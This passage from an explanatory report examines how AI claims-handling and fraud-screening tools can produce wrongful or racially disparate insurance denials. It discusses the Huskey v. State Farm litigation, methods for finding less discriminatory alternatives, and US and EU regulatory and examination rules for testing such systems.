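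The result for documents is the strongest. If we treat the respondents as simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gap is about 9 to 27 points. The result for interactions is weaker, and the complaint's interaction categories, "one-to-three" and "three or more", overlap.

In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged disparate impact and that a federal law leaving insurance regulation to the states blocked their claims. It also criticised the survey's response categories and said the survey might not have adjusted for factors other than race. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) dismissed two of the three housing-discrimination claims but let the third proceed. The judge wrote that the complaint didn't indicate whether the survey had adjusted for other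 factors, but that at this stage the disparity had to be plausible "rather than airtight".

State Farm's objection would matter much more at trial. If Black respondents had more complicated damage, for example, that could explain some of the extra paperwork. The survey also can't show that software caused the gap, because claims handlers might have asked for the documents on their own initiative.

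The plaintiffs describe machine-learning tools that predict fraud and sort claims into "low touch" ones, which the insurer pays quickly, and "high touch" ones, which it examines further. They also name a supplier whose product does this with predictive models or fixed rules. In a February 2024 order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether State Farm had any such tools, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". The plaintiffs don't allege that State Farm used a language model.

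The complaint quotes a consumer group to explain how a fraud model could become biased: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, and 200 of each group's claims are fraudulent. If the insurer investigates a random 10% of the first group's claims and 30% of the second's, and detects every fraud it investigates, it will record about 20 frauds in the first group and 60 in the second. A model trained on those records would associate the second group with three times as much fraud. An insurer can check for this bias by investigating a small random sample of all claims, regardless of fraud score.

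The magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, to the screening tools and left data on all affected claims for a second phase. In January 2025 the court denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, according to the Clearinghouse. Bailey later reported in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that the case was still in discovery and that State Farm denied the allegations. No court has decided whether State Farm's software treats Black homeowners worse.

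State Farm may not need to estimate customers' race to check for unequal treatment. The complaint says the company's website lists race among the information it collects about policyholders. If State Farm has this information for enough customers, it could compare document requests and delays by race for similar losses across all its claims, instead of relying on a survey with 151 Black respondents.

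### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An insurer that finds a gap should look for a way to reduce it without making the system much worse at its job. US law is another reason to do so. According to Orrick's *Challenge to HUD fair housing rule denied* (2023), the federal housing rule makes a policy with a discriminatory effect unlawful if it isn't necessary for a legitimate interest, or if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

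Suppose an insurer tests three versions of a fraud screen on the same claims, which include 200 known frauds and 10,000 honest claims from each of two groups:

| Version | Frauds caught | Honest claims delayed, group A | Honest claims delayed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 150 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Without past investigations | 148 | 600 | 900 |
| Without past investigations or address | 120 | 550 | 600 |

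The second version catches two fewer frauds than the current screen but delays 500 fewer honest claimants, so the insurer would struggle to justify keeping the current one. The third has the smallest gap but misses 30 more frauds than the current screen. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Scoles, 2026) cites a 2025 court decision that requires an alternative to be "equally effective". That requirement would probably rule out the third version and might lead to a dispute about the second. As with a referral threshold, the insurer should confirm its choice on new claims.

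An insurer that uses a language model can often create alternative versions of its assistant without further training. It can tell the assistant to accept photographs in place of receipts, remove old fraud flags from the file, or refer claims written in poor English to a person instead of refusing them. It then compares the gap in outcomes and the number of errors for each version.

Claimants who sue have a much harder task. Cen and colleagues explain that in US employment cases, the plaintiff first shows a disparity and the employer then shows that the practice serves a business need. The plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Training an alternative to a large commercial model would cost more than most plaintiffs can afford, and the developer may refuse to share its data.

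Their proposal is to show that a better model exists without building it. The plaintiff trains small models that put different weights on accuracy and on equal approval rates, then plots the prediction error and approval gap of each. The best results form a curve, called a Pareto frontier, which gives the lowest error achievable at each size of gap. In simplified form, Cen and colleagues' formula for a model with *N* adjustable parameters and *D* training examples is

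lowest error = curve(gap) + C₁ + C₂/*N*ᵃ + C₂/*D*ᵇ

A larger model or more data moves the curve down but doesn't change its shape, so the plaintiff can fit the constants on small models and calculate where the curve lies for a model as large as the insurer's. If the insurer's model has a much larger gap than the curve gives for the same error, a less discriminatory alternative should exist. The formula has seven constants, so seven small models could be enough. The plaintiff would still need a sample of the training and test data, and estimates of the size of the insurer's model and the amount of data used to train it.

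So far the evidence comes only from simulations. Cen and colleagues created 10,000 artificial records of 20 numbers each, and found that one set of constants fitted the results for models of different sizes reasonably well. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. They also trained far more than seven models, using 100 different weights with three runs each. Several sets of constants fitted the same results, and these could place the curve for a large model in different positions. An insurer's lawyers would surely raise this objection, and Cen and colleagues say they can't be certain how courts would receive such evidence.

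The method also measures only the gap in approval rates. That gap is zero for the two groups with 100 denials each, so the method would show no room for improvement even though one group has four times as many wrongful denials. Cen and colleagues leave other measures of fairness to future work. A plaintiff searching for a model with a smaller gap in wrongful denials would first need experts to establish which denials were wrong, and the experts would need access to the insurer's claim files.

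## What regulators and courts require and can find out

An insurer can test its assistant thoroughly without disclosing the results. Whether it has to test depends on where it operates and what kind of claims it handles. Most of the main rules require documents or require a person to approve denials, and some of the clearest testing duties cover only pricing and underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone.

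| Rule | Does it cover claims? | Main duty | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Yes | Written controls for AI, with testing encouraged | State examiners |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for medical care | Individual assessment, and a health professional's review of medical denials | Federal auditors; the public sees denial and appeal rates |
| California's law on medical necessity | Yes, for medical care | A clinician decides; the insurer periodically reviews the tool's performance | State regulators |
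| New York's circular letter | No | Fairness tests | State regulator |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Generally not | Testing and documentation for life and health insurance pricing | Public authorities |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Giving people their personal data on request | The claimant |

### State insurance rules

US states regulate most insurance, and the NAIC writes model rules that each state can adopt. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC tells insurers to ensure that decisions made or supported by AI are accurate and lawful, as Carrier Management (2023) reported. The bulletin lists documents that a regulator may request. It encourages testing for errors and bias but sets no method, sample size or pass mark. At a June 2026 meeting recorded by the NAIC (2026), the lawyer Fred Karlinsky said that 25 states had adopted the bulletin.

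Some states go further. Connecticut added an annual certification to its version, according to Day Pitney (2024), but insurers can certify their own controls without an outside check. A newer Connecticut proposal, which would matter more to claimants, would require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and to have ways of halting unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). California is still gathering information. Insurers have until 30 December to answer a survey about their AI, which will help the state decide whether to add safeguards (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

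Other testing rules do not cover claims. New York's regulator expects insurers to test predictive models for fairness, but its letter is about underwriting and pricing, according to Bailey (2024) in *NY’s proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*. Colorado's draft test for life insurers has the same limit. The NAIC is developing a framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers. These companies would have to register with state regulators and provide documentation for their models, according to Mondaq. But PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes the framework as covering pricing and underwriting of property and casualty insurance, so it would not apply to a company that sells only a claims assistant.

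### Rules on medical denials

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Federal guidance allows an algorithm to assist with these decisions, but a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care.

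The same rules now let insurers apply their own clinical criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and require insurers to publish them. Insurers' use of their own criteria caused many of the wrongful denials that HHS OIG found in 2022. Outside testers can write reference cases from the published criteria. But the rules don't set a maximum error rate and, as Mello and colleagues point out, don't require insurers to have a process for ensuring that their AI meets the standards.

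Several states have passed their own laws. California's, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed clinician to deny care as not medically necessary. It also requires health insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tools. This is closer to a testing requirement than most rules are, but an insurer can still choose an easy test. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", which could lead to disputes about an assistant that writes the summary a physician uses to decide.

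State insurance laws don't apply to every patient's health plan. Many large US employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules.

### General AI laws

Colorado passed its first general AI law in 2024, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. It treated insurers as compliant if they followed the state's separate insurance law on algorithms. The lawyer Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik told the NAIC's June meeting that the 2026 version, SB 26-189, requires companies to name a trained person with authority to override important automated decisions. She suggested it as a model for making insurers accountable to consumers, so it is unclear how far it directly binds their claims decisions. Such a person could correct Laura's payment, but the requirement wouldn't reveal how many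 other payments were wrong.

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse benefits, but not ordinary claims handling. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The date makes little difference to most claims assistants, which fall outside the list. EIOPA expects insurers to govern such systems under existing insurance law, with stronger controls where the risk is greater.

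### An examination, step by step

The NAIC is writing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for state examiners. It is optional for regulators, and PYMNTS notes that it isn't a certification, a rating or a new law. The NAIC (2026) introduced a fifth draft at the end of August. An examiner could use it on a motor insurer whose assistant summarises claims and suggests payments.

The examiner cites the legal authority for the request and the confidentiality rules that protect the answers. The insurer then fills in Exhibit A with the number of AI systems it uses in each area of the business, such as claims, fraud and customer service. For models that directly affect consumers, the insurer counts generative models and older statistical ones separately. It also provides an inventory of what each model does, how it affects consumers, and how risky the insurer considers it before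 any safeguards.

These counts could miss some assistants that affect claimants. Under the draft, a system has a direct consumer impact if it suggests or makes a decision. An insurer could classify an assistant that only summarises files as "support" and not count it, even though a summary can influence the reviewer. The examiner would then have to notice the assistant in the inventory.

In Exhibit B, the insurer explains how it controls its AI, including how it finds and corrects errors and how it tracks complaints caused by AI. It also says whether people independent of the developers test the system and whether it cut staff when it introduced the assistant. It can answer partly by citing pages of its internal policies, which show the examiner what staff are supposed to do.

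In Exhibit C, the insurer describes the models it classes as high-risk under its own criteria. For each one, it reports the version, the developer, the known limitations, and how it tests for accuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance. It also gives the date of the last test and any regulatory action over the model. Exhibit D covers the data behind the models, including medical records, crime statistics, voice analysis and race, and the outside companies that supplied them.

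A careful examiner could find several problems by comparing the answers. If the last test was in March and the current version dates from July, nobody has tested the version now in use. If the fraud model uses addresses and the insurer describes no comparison between groups, the insurer probably hasn't tested for bias. An insurer that reports "95% accuracy" without separating wrongful denials from wrongful payments has left out the figure that matters most to claimants.

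None of these answers identifies a wrongly denied claim. To find one, the examiner has to request claim files and have someone decide them again. A small random sample may miss a serious fault. If the assistant misreads an exclusion that matters in 1% of claims, there is a 37% chance that 100 random files include none of those claims. The examiner could instead request 100 files in which the assistant applied that exclusion. The insurer's own list of limitations in Exhibit C can help the examiner choose which files to request.

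Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August that he would want evidence beyond a written policy. An insurer should be able to show what it did when monitoring found a problem, and give an example of a person changing or stopping an AI result. He considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. But a single example of a reviewer overruling the assistant is also weak evidence, because the insurer chooses which one to show. An examiner would learn much more from the share of known errors that reviewers catch.

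### Results of the pilot

Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began trying out the questions in March 2026. Some added them to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. By June at least one state had reached Exhibit C, but others had not yet sent anything.

The pilot has mainly improved the questions examiners ask insurers. NAIC's summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists an explicit request for a model inventory, which examiners had expected but not clearly asked for. It also lists new questions about how insurers explain AI decisions and oversee models from outside suppliers. A Florida regulator called the process effective because the states had worked together closely. The August update gives no count of errors or missing tests at the participating insurers, so there is little public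 evidence yet that the questions uncover harm.

The working group planned to consider a final version at its national meeting in November, after two more rounds of public comment. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a request, even during the pilot, as an early examination that could influence what regulators look at next.

### What lawsuits can uncover

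Claimants who sue can ask the court to order the insurer to hand over internal records. According to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to seek the data used to train the AI. They argue that software designed to optimise payouts may support a claim of bad faith, meaning the insurer treated the policyholder unreasonably.

Training data could reveal that a model learned from the insurer's past denials, but other records may be more useful for a single disputed claim. The assistant's instructions would show whether the insurer told it to look for reasons to refuse. The retrieved policy passages would show whether the assistant had the right exception, and the software's log would show whether the reviewer opened the file. The claimant can obtain these records only if the insurer kept them.

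It is also hard to request records about a system that may not exist, as Jacqueline Huskey found when she sued State Farm over its alleged screening tools. A state examiner could ask about such tools in Exhibit A, but the answers are confidential, so they wouldn't normally help Huskey.

Court records can become public, though judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive records sealed. Lawsuits are also slow. The cases against UnitedHealth and Cigna both began in 2023, and neither is likely to reach trial before late 2027. Even the internal documents that UnitedHealth has to hand over may not contain an error rate, because that case is about who made the decisions.

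### What a claimant can find out

Most claimants never sue, so the denial letter is their main source of information. US state laws generally require an insurer to give a reasonable explanation for refusing a claim. Under the more specific federal rules for employer health plans, the letter must state the reasons, the plan terms behind them and any missing information that could change the outcome. The patient can also request free copies of the documents relevant to the claim, including ones the plan produced while deciding it.

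A patient who receives the assistant's summary this way could compare it with her medical records and notice if it omits a test result. But she may not know there is a summary to ask for. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of health insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients.

In the EU, data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. If Marta lived there, she could ask her motor insurer for the assistant's notes on her injury and any fraud flag on her file. If the insurer had refused her claim without meaningful human involvement, she could also ask for an explanation of how the system used her data, have a person review the decision, and contest it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company can't refuse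 such an explanation just by invoking trade secrets, and that a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interest against the person's.

Marta could use these rights to find a mistake in her own file. They wouldn't give her the assistant's error rate or the results of a fairness test, because those aren't data about her. She might also struggle to get the mistake corrected. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, described a "nobody home" problem, in which departments and suppliers each run part of a process and the customer can't reach anyone who understands enough of it to help.

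### The dispute over outside testing

Consumer advocates and researchers want more than access to individual files. Mello and colleagues write that many health insurers don't document their models' accuracy or test them for bias. They cite one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, which they consider too many to oversee properly. They want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they used them and what the results were. An outside test would check those results independently.

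Insurers already object to the examiners' questions. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that the questions would need more drafts. In June, Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked for clearer definitions and a narrower scope, and asked whether simple rule-based models would count as AI. These requests are reasonable, since an insurer could spend much of its testing budget on old formulas that harm few people, but they would be a poor reason to exempt a rule-based system that denies claims in bulk, as Robodebt and PxDx illustrate.

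Cost is a stronger objection for small insurers. Suppose an outside test uses 1,000 reference cases, and two experts each spend half an hour on every case. At $150 an hour, their work costs $150,000. That is 75 cents per claim for an insurer with 200,000 claims a year, but $30 per claim for one with 5,000. Small insurers that use the same standard policy wording could share the cases, though each would still need to test its own assistant.

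Trade secrets need not prevent outside testing, because a tester can send cases through the assistant and score the answers without seeing the model's code or training data. Suppliers are often a bigger obstacle. Imsirovic told regulators that insurers can find it difficult to get contracts that let them test a supplier's system or require notice of important updates. A legal duty to test could strengthen insurers' bargaining position, because a supplier that refused to allow testing would lose its insurance customers.

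National insurers also have good reason to worry about conflicting state rules. In the discussions about registering outside suppliers, the industry asked for one state's registration to count in others, and Silverstein (2026) reported in March that regulators were considering comments that could narrow the requirements. The examiners' draft partly addresses the problem by letting a state accept answers an insurer has already given elsewhere, but each state can still add its own questions. If several states required outside tests with different definitions of a wrongful denial, an insurer might have to pay experts to judge the same claims several times.

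A regulator could sensibly start with a common test for assistants that can recommend refusing medical care, because wrongful denials can seriously harm patients and testers can check the recommendations against Medicare's published criteria. The regulator should choose the tester, since a company that depends on insurers for contracts has a reason to go easy on them. The regulator could publish each insurer's rates of wrongful denial and wrongful payment while keeping the test cases secret.
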